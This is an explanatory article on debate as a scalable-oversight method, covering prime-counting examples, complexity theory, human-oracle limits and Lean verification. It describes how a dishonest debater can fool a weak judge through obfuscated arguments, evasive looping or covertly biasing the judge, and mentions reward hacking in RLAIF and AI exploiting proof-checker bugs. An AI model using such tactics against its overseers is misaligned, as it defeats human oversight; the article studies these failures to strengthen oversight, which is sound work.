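# Single-step verifiability in AI safety via debate

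## How debate narrows a dispute to one claim the judge can settle

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, who decides which of them won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the idea. Debate belongs to a family of methods called scalable oversight, which the UK AI Security Institute describes as aiming to reduce hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable.

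Developers need such methods because, in much of AI training, a person scores what the system did and the system learns to do more of whatever scored well. This works as long as the person can tell good results from bad ones. Irving and colleagues describe tasks of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, a person can do the task and the system copies the person. In harder ones, the person cannot do the task but can recognize a good result, such as a robot doing a backflip. In harder ones still, the result may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so a second system has to point it out. But the second system may be wrong about the flaw, and then someone has to point out the error in the criticism, and so on. Continuing this exchange leads to a debate between two evenly matched systems.

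### The game

Both debaters see the question and each states an answer, though they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge that "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. Each debater chooses which answer to defend, so neither has to argue for one it believes to be false.

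Irving and colleagues rest the usefulness of debate on their central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is right, a debater who opens with a false answer will usually lose to an opponent who exposes it, and the best policy for both is to tell the truth and defend it well. We can call how much more often a debater wins by defending the true answer than by defending a false one, when both play well, the truth advantage. Irving and colleagues did not prove that this advantage is positive for human judges. They treated it as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

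Debate is a training method. Copies of one model debate each other many times, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself, and the developer uses the judge's verdicts to adjust the model. The goal is a model that opens with a true answer, so that users can get the answer without a debate. A later paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), instead proposes running the debate while the system is in use, without human feedback, and trusting the answer unless the opposing debater points out a flaw.

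Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* has since tested the method on language models, training them on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. When a single model was trained directly on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising, but the model's real accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training by debate reduced this problem.

### Counting primes

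The clearest example in the 2018 paper is counting the primes up to some very large number. The judge can test whether any one number is prime but doesn't have time to test them all. Alice, the first debater, states a count for the whole range and one for its lower half, and subtracting gives her count for the upper half. If her overall count is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, because two true counts would add up to the true total. Bob, her opponent, picks a half whose count is false. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and they continue until one number remains, which the judge tests.

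Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes from 1 to 20, when there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | What Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9 | 8 | 5 in 1–10, 4 in 11–20 | 1–10 |
| 1–10 | 5 | 4 | 3 in 1–5, 2 in 6–10 | 6–10 |
| 6–10 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 6–8, 1 in 9–10 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

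The judge now has one question left, whether 9 is prime. It is 3 times 3, so Alice loses.

Wherever Alice hid the surplus prime, she would have had to count it in one half or the other at every split, and Bob would have challenged that half. If she had told the truth, her claims about both halves would have been true at every stage, and whichever one Bob challenged would have led to a number about which she was right. Twenty numbers took four splits. Each split roughly halves the range, so a million numbers need about twenty splits and a billion about thirty. The judge's work hardly grows, because it consists of a little adding and subtracting at each split and one primality test at the end.

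### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate in ordinary language with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then says the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Unless Alice can answer that, Bob wins.

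The dispute has narrowed from which destination is better to how quickly a passport can be issued. Neither debater has gone through the beaches in Bali or the pleasant Alaskan summer, or asked whether Hawaii is better than both. If Alice had switched to Hawaii at her second turn, she would have lost immediately, because dropping Alaska concedes that Bali was a good enough reply to it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people don't naturally talk this way, but they have in mind debaters at the end of training, who already use the best arguments they have.

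In this debate, a judge who decided as soon as they felt sure would have decided too early, possibly at two different points. The debate therefore ends when the losing side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. *AI safety via debate* treats this as the point at which the judge can judge correctly. But the rule ensures only that no further argument would change the verdict, and a judge with a fixed false belief about passport offices would be just as hard to persuade. As a partial check, the paper proposes asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the opinion is still changing back and forth at the end, the debate has not worked.

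Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give a programming example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first debater traces the function on that input, and the reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a software library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge now only has to look up which version is in use, which doesn't require understanding the program.

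### Four things that have to go right

Researchers use the term decomposition for breaking a claim into sub-claims that together settle it. The leaf claim is the last claim the debaters reach, and the judge settles it directly. It might be a claim such as that 9 is prime, that a passport takes two weeks, or that the library is a certain version. Four separate conditions must hold for a verdict on the leaf claim to be a good verdict on the original question, and discussions of debate often fail to distinguish them.

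The debaters first have to narrow the dispute to a claim the judge can settle. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which people debated tricky physics questions. When the debaters could write whatever they liked, the dishonest one would ignore questions, pretend not to understand them, or repeat the most compelling part of the argument in slightly different words, and the dispute never narrowed. The researchers then required the debaters to narrow the dispute by limiting each new round to one claim and one objection to it. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

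A debate can go in circles without reaching a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a dishonest debater who causes this by asking the same question whenever it can choose the next topic. Their remedy was to deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing the topic. If the original claim is false, the debate must also end at a false claim. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can locate the flaw although each step could be checked, so the honest debater does not know which step to pursue.

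Whatever the judge sees at the leaf also has to be genuine. *AI Safety via Debate* makes this a condition of debate working, noting that it is no use debating how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. The design of the paper's one experiment guaranteed that the evidence was genuine. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed. A debater could pick misleading pixels but could not alter them. Given six pixels chosen at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the debaters chose the six, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9 percent of the debates. The prime number example meets the condition automatically, since 9 is the same number whoever brings it up. In the passport example, the judge has only Bob's word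 unless Bob can produce a page from the passport office, and that page has to be real.

Even when the evidence is genuine, the judge has to read it correctly, and the mathematical theory of debate assumes that they do. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the judges in their theory are "limited but free of error". Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theoretical work models human judgement as a black-box oracle, which answers questions with no account of how. The theory takes the oracle's answers as the standard of correctness, so the oracle cannot be mistaken. People can make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion.

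The leaf must also bear on the question it came from. For prime counts, addition ensures this, provided the ranges do not overlap. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, and supports this by claiming that two are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the judge will find that leaf true, since 5 and 7 are both prime. But the total is wrong, because the count of primes up to 5 already includes 5. Barnes and colleagues catch this by cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent that has no access to the later debate. The copy therefore can't choose its definition of "between" to suit the later arguments.

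Li and colleagues treat the link between leaf and question more formally. Both sides first agree on an aggregator, a rule that turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim above them, and the judge must be able to verify easily that the rule is good. The rule might require every sub-claim to hold, or only a majority. Suppose a finding stands if most of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it. If Alice says that 50 of them do, her claim fails if a single one of the 50 is bad, and Bob may have to check them all to find it. If she says that two thirds do, and the finding is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can then pick one at random from the papers she relies on and catch her at least one time in four. A decomposition is stable if, as in the two-thirds case, a few wrong sub-claims do not flip the conclusion.

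Single-step verifiability is the assumption that the judge settles the disputed leaf claim correctly, which requires both genuine evidence and a sound reading of it. It does not cover whether the debaters reach the right leaf or how that leaf bears on the original question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinctions. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use, and this one lists "good human input" as a key assumption, separate from the assumption that debaters cannot win with obfuscated arguments. The paper also considers whether the structure of a debate leads towards truth and whether small errors would change its outcome, and it treats both questions as separate from the accuracy of the judges.

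### One verdict for the whole tree

The judge checks only the final claim. In the debate about the numbers from 1 to 20, the judge tested only 9, and accepted Alice's counts for 11–20, 1–5 and 6–8 only because Bob, who stood to gain by challenging them, did not. Accepting them on that basis is reasonable as long as the judge's final check is sound. If the judge wrongly believes that 9 is prime, Alice wins with a false total and training rewards her for it, even though Bob made no mistakes.

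Buhl and colleagues compare a debate with a hypothetical process, impractical to run, that would produce every argument and counterargument and have judges assess every path through them. A real debate follows one path and treats it as representative of the rest. The usual defence of this is an analogy with Go, which goes back to "AI safety via debate" (2018). The best opening move in Go depends on the entire tree of possible games, yet one game between strong players is evidence about which move is best. The analogy holds for the players, but it is less reassuring about how a debate ends, because the rules of Go determine the score, while a debate's judge can be persuaded to decide wrongly.

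*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a judge may need to read. In one of its constructions, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and Bob points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit of *s* gates that comes to log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. This saves expensive human time, but the verdict on the whole circuit then depends on the judge checking that one gate correctly.

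Barnes and colleagues chose to rest the decision on one very small claim because they expected a judge outside the field to assess it better than the overall strength of two large arguments. Researchers disagree about this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras regard one checkable step as enough, and prove that under certain assumptions a fixed number of human judgements can verify a very long computation. Barnes and Christiano think that finding the flawed step is the harder problem, since an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* argues that the weakness is the judge, whose mistakes may follow a pattern that trained debaters steer towards. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) does not force the debate down to a single claim, and lets the judge question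 the debaters, read the passages they quote and rule on the whole exchange.

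## The case that one checkable step is enough

Irving and colleagues had a mathematical reason to expect that a judge who can check one small step could supervise debaters far more capable than the judge. If the judge is a fast, accurate program and both debaters play perfectly, debate gives the right answer to questions far harder than the program could answer alone. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, call this range of questions PSPACE.

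### What a fast judge can decide

A yes-or-no question is in PSPACE if a computer can answer it using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. There is no limit on time, and because the computer can overwrite its memory, it may run for an enormous number of steps. Irving and colleagues give examples that include simulating a physical system for exponentially many steps, as long as the description of its state stays small, and working out who wins a game of Go that has a limit on turns. For Go, a program can explore the possible games one at a time and remember only the current one.

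The Go example shows how PSPACE connects to debate. Black can force a win if there is a move for Black such that, for every reply by White, there is a further move for Black such that, for every further reply, and so on until the end, Black has the higher score. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", the general form is:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here *q* is the question, *x₀* is Alice's opening statement, *x₁* is Bob's reply, and so on. H is the judge, a program that reads the finished exchange and outputs 1 if Alice has won. It must run in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Under perfect play, Alice wins if the formula is true, because she has a good answer to anything Bob might say, and Bob wins if it is false. A standard theorem supplies a formula of this kind for every question in PSPACE, so perfectly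 played debate can decide any of these questions.

Irving and colleagues compare debates of different lengths with familiar ways of training AI systems:

| Statements before the verdict | What the judge does | Questions this can settle | Comparable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answers the question alone | P: a computer can solve them in polynomial time | Supervised learning, where the system imitates correct answers |
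| One, from Alice | Checks the answer Alice proposes | NP: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Reinforcement learning, where the system learns from scores |
| Two, from Alice and then Bob | Checks Alice's answer in the light of Bob's best objection | Σ₂P, one level above NP | Games of two rounds |
| As many as some fixed power of the question's length | Scores the finished exchange | PSPACE | Longer games, such as Go |

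The judge is a polynomial-time program in every row, and only the debaters' work grows. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take from it that the supervisor need not limit the system.

### A judge chosen to fit the problem

Under the theorem, "we can choose a polynomial time judge" for any problem in PSPACE so that perfect play solves it. The theorist therefore picks a judge to suit the given problem. For Go, the judge applies the rules and counts the score, and for prime counting, it tests one number. Such a judge cannot be mistaken, because its verdicts define what the formula means.

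A human judge comes first, misconceptions included, and the debate solves whatever problem that judge's verdicts define. If a person who believes that 9 is prime takes H's place, the mathematics still holds, and perfect debaters will correctly count the numbers that this person takes to be prime.

Irving and colleagues read the theorem as showing that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits debate, and they leave open whether people are above that threshold. If people fall short, Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to judges who do well on independent tests, training judges, or identifying the questions people judge badly and not using debate for them.

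Their most ambitious example has a judge settling a claim without knowing what its words mean. Alice and Bob are debating a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob says that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge cannot follow any of this, so the debate goes on until it reaches a single inference in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them. There are three premises:

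- The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
- Forgetful functors are unique.
- Left adjoints are unique.

The conclusion is that the free functor from sets to groups is unique. Alice accepts the premises and denies the conclusion.

A judge with some basic mathematics can treat the technical terms as blanks. If X is the L of an F, there is only one F, and each F has only one L, then there is only one X. In the same way, if a village has only one school and each school has only one head teacher, the village has only one head teacher. So Alice is wrong and Bob wins. She cannot deny a premise, because she accepted every earlier step when she claimed to have found the *first* mistake.

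The judge has checked only that the conclusion follows from the premises, and takes the premises as true because both debaters accept them, as with Alice's unchallenged counts in the prime number debate. By "unique", category theorists mean that any two left adjoints of the same functor have the same structure, not that there is literally only one. This does no harm if the word keeps the same sense throughout. But a debater who used it to mean "the same structure" in a premise and "only one" in the conclusion could get an invalid inference past a judge who checked only its form, unless the opponent noticed the change.

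Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy. They ask how well people can check logical statements full of words they do not understand, and whether a debater could get away with a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw the other debater fails to point out. They also imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can keep only three in mind at a time. In theory this limit does not matter, since an amateur can judge a Go game by checking that each move is legal and then counting the score, but they suspect that people would judge less well under it. They think experiments should settle these questions. They are much less worried about debates that end in an admission that nobody can tell: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

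### Adding a human to the mathematics

The 2018 theorem has two further limits, both unrelated to the judge. It assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one might be able to win only by doing an impossible amount of work. It also covers only processes with no randomness. Suppose the question is what typically happens when someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, and Alice answers that it comes up heads every time. Bob can ask about any single toss, but heads is a plausible result for that toss. Every step passes inspection, although the chance of the whole sequence is one in 2¹⁰⁰.

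*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* removes both limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a task as a list of instructions, some of which call for a human judgement. A black-box "human oracle" supplies these judgements and also represents other outside information, such as search results and sensor readings. The debaters, trained on a great deal of human text, predict what people would say, and only the judge asks actual people.

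In the simpler version of the protocol, people always give the same answer to the same question. The debate then runs like the one about a logic circuit. Alice writes out every step, Bob names one that she got wrong, and the judge checks it, asking a person if the step calls for a human judgement. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong given the steps it relies on, and an honest Bob can find it by carrying out the instructions himself. The judge needs a fixed amount of human judgement, however long the task is. The motivating example is a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A human rater would read only a few sentences of it.

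The honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This result applies only to tasks that a person could in principle have checked by reading every step.

The opposing debater matters because the human is a black box. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s how a single powerful but untrusted machine can convince a weak one of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE by answering carefully chosen questions. Those methods need an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that if the result depends on every human answer being right, a judge facing a single AI system has to check all of them, whereas in a debate Bob points to the wrong one.

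Chen and colleagues show that the judge can do without the second debater, Bob, if the decomposition is stable, because checking a sample of its steps is then enough. They consider stability a natural requirement when people are the oracle, since people make mistakes anyway. They also doubt that developers can count on having two evenly matched systems, one of which is truthful. The doubt about truthfulness is more serious for doubly-efficient debate, because the honest side there can be much weaker than its opponent.

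### When people disagree

In the main version of the protocol, different people may answer the same question differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the oracle as picking a person at random and asking them. In their example, a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn gives instructions for a literature review. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and people will not always agree on which studies have one.

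Suppose Alice reaches this instruction for a particular study. She states the probability that a randomly chosen person would call the study flawed, say 0.75, rather than declaring it flawed or sound.

The debaters then draw a random number together. Each asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole-number part. For example, 0.62 and 0.55 add to 1.17, which gives 0.17. This is below 0.75, so the debate proceeds as if a person had called the study flawed, and Alice leaves it out. If the result had been above 0.75, she would have kept it in. Neither debater can control the result, because it is random as long as one of the two numbers is. In the coin example, Alice could no longer choose heads every time.

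After each step, Bob may stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. If he does, the judge asks many people that one question and compares the share who say "flawed" with Alice's probability. Alice loses if the two are too far apart, and Bob loses if they are close. If Bob never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step is the verdict and the judge asks no one.

If an honest Bob lets every step pass, all of Alice's probabilities are very likely to be nearly right. Her run through the instructions is then what would have happened with a slightly different population of raters. The remaining worry is that many slight differences could add up to a different final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude this with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the result can change when the raters change. Let M be the instructions, O the real population of raters and O′ another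 one. M is K-Lipschitz if, for every such O′,

|P(M gives "yes" with O) − P(M gives "yes" with O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of "yes" on any one question).

If K is 1, changing the probability that people answer "yes" to each question by up to one percentage point changes the probability of a "yes" result by less than one percentage point. This is true of an average but not of an odd-or-even count. Suppose the task is to ask 100 people a question and report whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If everyone is certain to answer "no", the number is always even. If each person instead has a one percent chance of answering "yes", the number is odd about 43 percent of the time. K for this task is 100, and in general it can be as large as the number of steps.

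Given this condition, the theorem guarantees that an honest Alice wins at least three debates in five, whatever Bob does, if the instructions, carried out with real people, would give "yes" more than two thirds of the time. If they would give "yes" less than one third of the time, an honest Bob limits Alice to at most two wins in five. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between these win rates.

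### How many people the judge has to ask

The theorem is often summarized as needing only a constant amount of human judgement. In complexity theory, "constant" means that the number does not grow with the length of the task, and it may still be enormous. When Bob stops the debate, the judge collects *r* answers, where

*r* = 192 *d*² log 100, and *d* = 150*K* rounded up to a whole number.

The logarithm is natural, about 4.605. For K = 1, *d* is 150, *d*² is 22,500, and *r* is about 19.9 million, so the judge would ask that many people one question about one study.

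The number is so large because the judge has to detect very small errors. Alice loses if her figure is off by 1/(4*d*) or more, which for K = 1 is a sixth of a percentage point. If she says 75 percent, the raters' share has to lie between about 74.8 and 75.2 percent. The number is also large partly because the proof uses a loose statistical bound. By a standard sample-size calculation, about two million answers would give the same precision, which is still far more than anyone would collect to settle one step of a literature review.

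The number also grows with the square of K. For the odd-or-even task, K = 100 gives about 199 billion answers, although the judge could have asked the 100 people directly. Even at K = 1, settling one challenge takes about 20 million human answers, so having a person answer at every step of the instructions takes fewer unless the instructions call for more judgements than that. Using ten raters per challenge would be workable, but the theorem would not cover it, because ten raters are too few to tell 75 percent from 60 percent.

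The debaters need good estimates too. In the proof, each honest debater simulates an even larger sample at every step, about 80 million answers for a task with a million steps. A real language model would presumably state its estimate directly. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their theoretical model may overestimate AI systems by assuming they can predict human judgements very accurately.

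In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their result about circuits to everything that debate can decide efficiently. They estimate that the judge reads about 20 bits of a million-bit question, and they prove that no judge can do much better when the answer depends on every bit. By comparison, the judge needs about 20 million answers when the last step is a matter of what people think rather than a logic gate. The 2026 paper leaves open how including human judgements in the protocol would change its count of the bits the judge reads.

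### What the guarantee covers

In the caffeine debate, Alice's figure of 75 percent is right if 75 percent of raters would call the study flawed, whether or not it is. In this theory, an honest debater is one who predicts the raters accurately. If the study is sound but most raters misread its design in the same way, the accurate prediction is that they will call it flawed, and Bob loses if he challenges that prediction. Asking 20 million people instead of 20 measures their opinion more precisely but doesn't correct a mistake they share.

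The theorem therefore guarantees agreement with what people would say if they checked every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they use real people because they want trained models to make decisions that actual humans would agree with. For some purposes this is exactly right. If a company wants to know whether customers will understand a contract, the customers' understanding is the fact in question. But human judgement is only evidence about whether caffeine helps students learn, so on that question the guarantee extends to the truth only as far as the raters are right.

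Single-step verifiability is therefore built into the theory's definitions. The oracle stands for both the person who reads the evidence and the search engine or sensor that supplies it, so the model cannot represent a forged or misread page. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the oracle is in practice "likely to be flawed". They regard letting its answers vary as a partial remedy and leave as an open problem what happens when the oracle is simply wrong about some questions.

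The theorem also covers only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater who wants both to win and to plant another idea in the judge's mind. Because the judge tolerates small errors, the debater can shift each probability slightly in a chosen direction without losing. The information conveyed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the judge may reach the right answer to the question but end up with a biased view of something else.

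### Proofs that a computer can check

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote out their main theorem in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a computer checks every step. The resulting code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, covers the protocol's correctness, with a slightly different definition of the Lipschitz condition and different constants from the paper's. It shows that the theorem follows from its definitions, but Lean cannot check whether people resemble the oracle in those definitions.

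Single-step verifiability holds almost completely for proofs written in Lean. Each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks whether it does. Checking a step doesn't depend on a rater's opinion or on a document that might be forged.

Formal mathematics is also a domain where debate adds little. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day. In a debate about this proof, Bob would name a faulty line for the kernel to check, but the kernel can check every line. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checker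 accepted all 1,468,418 declarations, the definitions and theorems that make up the proof, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A debate would have saved those three minutes but made the result depend on Bob's ability to find a mistake. Irving and colleagues used a proof thousands of pages long to motivate debate in 2018, but nobody needs a debate about such a proof once someone has written it in Lean.

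People still had to judge whether the statement Alpöge proved is the Riemann hypothesis, because the kernel could not. Mathlib, the community's shared library of mathematics, defines the hypothesis in a single short formula that experts in number theory and in Lean had already examined. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines is that formula, so people had to judge only that one line.

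The kernel's own correctness also took work. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including the Lean kernel. Two of his August 2026 postmortems dealt with kernel bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes the resulting worry that an AI system asked for a proof might exploit a bug to get a false one accepted. He had not seen any system do this unless someone asked it to. He and Anthropic's Claude built the checker that later took three minutes to check the Riemann hypothesis, and proved that it accepts only consistent mathematics, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Developers can repair a kernel once for every proof it will ever check, which nobody can do for a population of human raters.

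Most reasoning has no Lean version, and much AI-written mathematics still lacks one. The Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a batch of 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. A debater who pointed to the wrong sign would have given the judge a single step to check, which a person could probably have done by hand.

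## The case that finding the flaw is the harder problem

Somebody had to find that wrong sign before anyone could check it. Barnes and Christiano think debate is most likely to fail at finding the flaw. A dishonest debater may win even if every step of the argument is simple enough for the judge to check, because the honest debater can tell that the argument is wrong but can't find the error.

### Experts arguing about an ice cube

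This view came from watching people debate. In the OpenAI experiments, Barnes and colleagues took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most readers. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, the melted ice is that weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing. Two people who understood the puzzle debated it, one of them arguing for a wrong answer, before a judge who did not understand it. The judge had at most ten minutes. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time, so that lying would be a clearly losing strategy.

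Early debates did not work well, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Paid online workers did worse, partly through inattention, so the team later accepted only judges who got five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The team also made the rules stricter. Each debater backed a claim with two to four shorter ones, in at most 250 characters, and the opponent objected to some of them. The next round covered one disputed objection. The team let the dishonest debater choose that objection so that the test of the rules would be hard.

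The new rules and cross-examination made evasion harder, but the rules also required the judge to assume that an argument had no flaws if the opposing debater could not show one. A dishonest debater could therefore make a very large argument with a small mistake somewhere in it and leave the honest debater to find the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments. The debater starts with an answer that may be false and picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim must be strong enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it, and it must sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends the sub-claim in the same way and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has a set of false claims that the judge has accepted,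 from which almost anything follows.

They found that they could build an argument like this for every physics question they had studied, including one about a train on a circular track and one about a ball on a string. At each early split it was unclear which half held the mistake, and they knew no way to find it except to read every claim. Honest arguments looked much the same. An expert often knows an answer through intuition built up on many similar problems, and has to replace that intuition with a long explicit argument for a layperson. They wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had about thirty claims before it was half finished. Some of the leaves depended on differences of a few percentage points.

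This evidence consists of arguments that a few skilled people built and could not distinguish from honest ones. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that the experiments since then had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

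### A 617-digit number

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is about RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

A computer can show that a number has smaller factors without finding one. If an odd number N is prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. Better tests of this kind work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits. Finding the factors of such a number is much harder, and a widely used form of encryption depends on that difficulty.

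Bob, who is honest, reports that a test shows RSA-2048 to be composite, meaning that it has smaller factors. He backs this with a proof that the test is reliable. Alice says that it has no factors, and gives two sub-claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Together these claims imply her answer, so Bob knows that at least one is false. At this first split he can tell which, although Barnes and Christiano intend him to have no idea. Of two different prime factors, the smaller lies below the square root of the number and the larger lies above it, so wherever Alice puts X, Bob can name a claim that is false. His difficulty begins at the next step. Suppose he disputes her claim about the numbers below the square root, and she splits that range at a point where the smaller factor is equally likely to be on either side. One of her new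 claims is true and the other is false, and Bob can't tell which without locating the factor.

If Bob guesses at each split, he has one chance in 1,024 of choosing correctly ten times in a row, and it takes about a thousand splits to get down to a single number. The judge then only has to divide RSA-2048 by that number and check for a remainder. The judge would do this without error and would almost always find that Alice was right about the number, so Bob would almost always lose even though single-step verifiability holds perfectly.

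Alice can also make Bob's complaint against him, saying that his proof about the test has a mistake somewhere but that she can't say where. Whatever the judge checks is correct in Bob's proof and almost always correct in Alice's argument.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular trick to succeed in a real debate. Bob could explain to the judge that mistakes in a short proof are easy to find and factors of huge numbers are not, so a failed search for a mistake is much stronger evidence than a failed search for factors. They worry that an honest debater had no such difference to point to in the physics arguments.

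### One false claim in four

They also give a construction in formal logic, which shows that the trick does not depend on prime numbers. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks any statement A that both debaters think has an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A then F". In formal logic, because F is false, "if A then F" is false when A is true and true when A is false, so exactly one of her two assertions is false.

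Alice now defends each assertion in the same way, using two more even-odds statements, B and C:

1. If B then A.
2. If "if B then A", then A.
3. If C then "if A then F".
4. If "if C then 'if A then F'", then "if A then F".

Claims 1 and 2 together give A, and claims 3 and 4 together give "if A then F". From these F follows, so the reasoning is valid and the error has to be in one of the four claims. Which one it is depends on A, B and C:

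| A | Other statement that matters | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1 |
| False | B is false | 2 |
| True | C is true | 3 |
| True | C is false | 4 |

In the top row, B is true and A is false, so claim 1 is false. This makes the condition of claim 2 false, so claim 2 is true. Claims 3 and 4 are true because both end in "if A then F", which is true whenever A is false.

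The four rows are equally likely, so Bob's best guess is right a quarter of the time. With only four claims, he could have the judge check them all. But Alice can repeat the step as often as she likes, and each repetition doubles the number of claims while leaving exactly one false. After twenty repetitions there are about a million claims, and a judge who checks one of them will almost certainly find it true.

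Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. They would if the argument is short, or if it is robust enough to fail only when many of its parts are wrong. This restriction shrinks what debate between players with realistic computing power can decide from PSPACE to the complexity class MA, which covers questions whose answer has a proof short enough to write out and check using some random choices.

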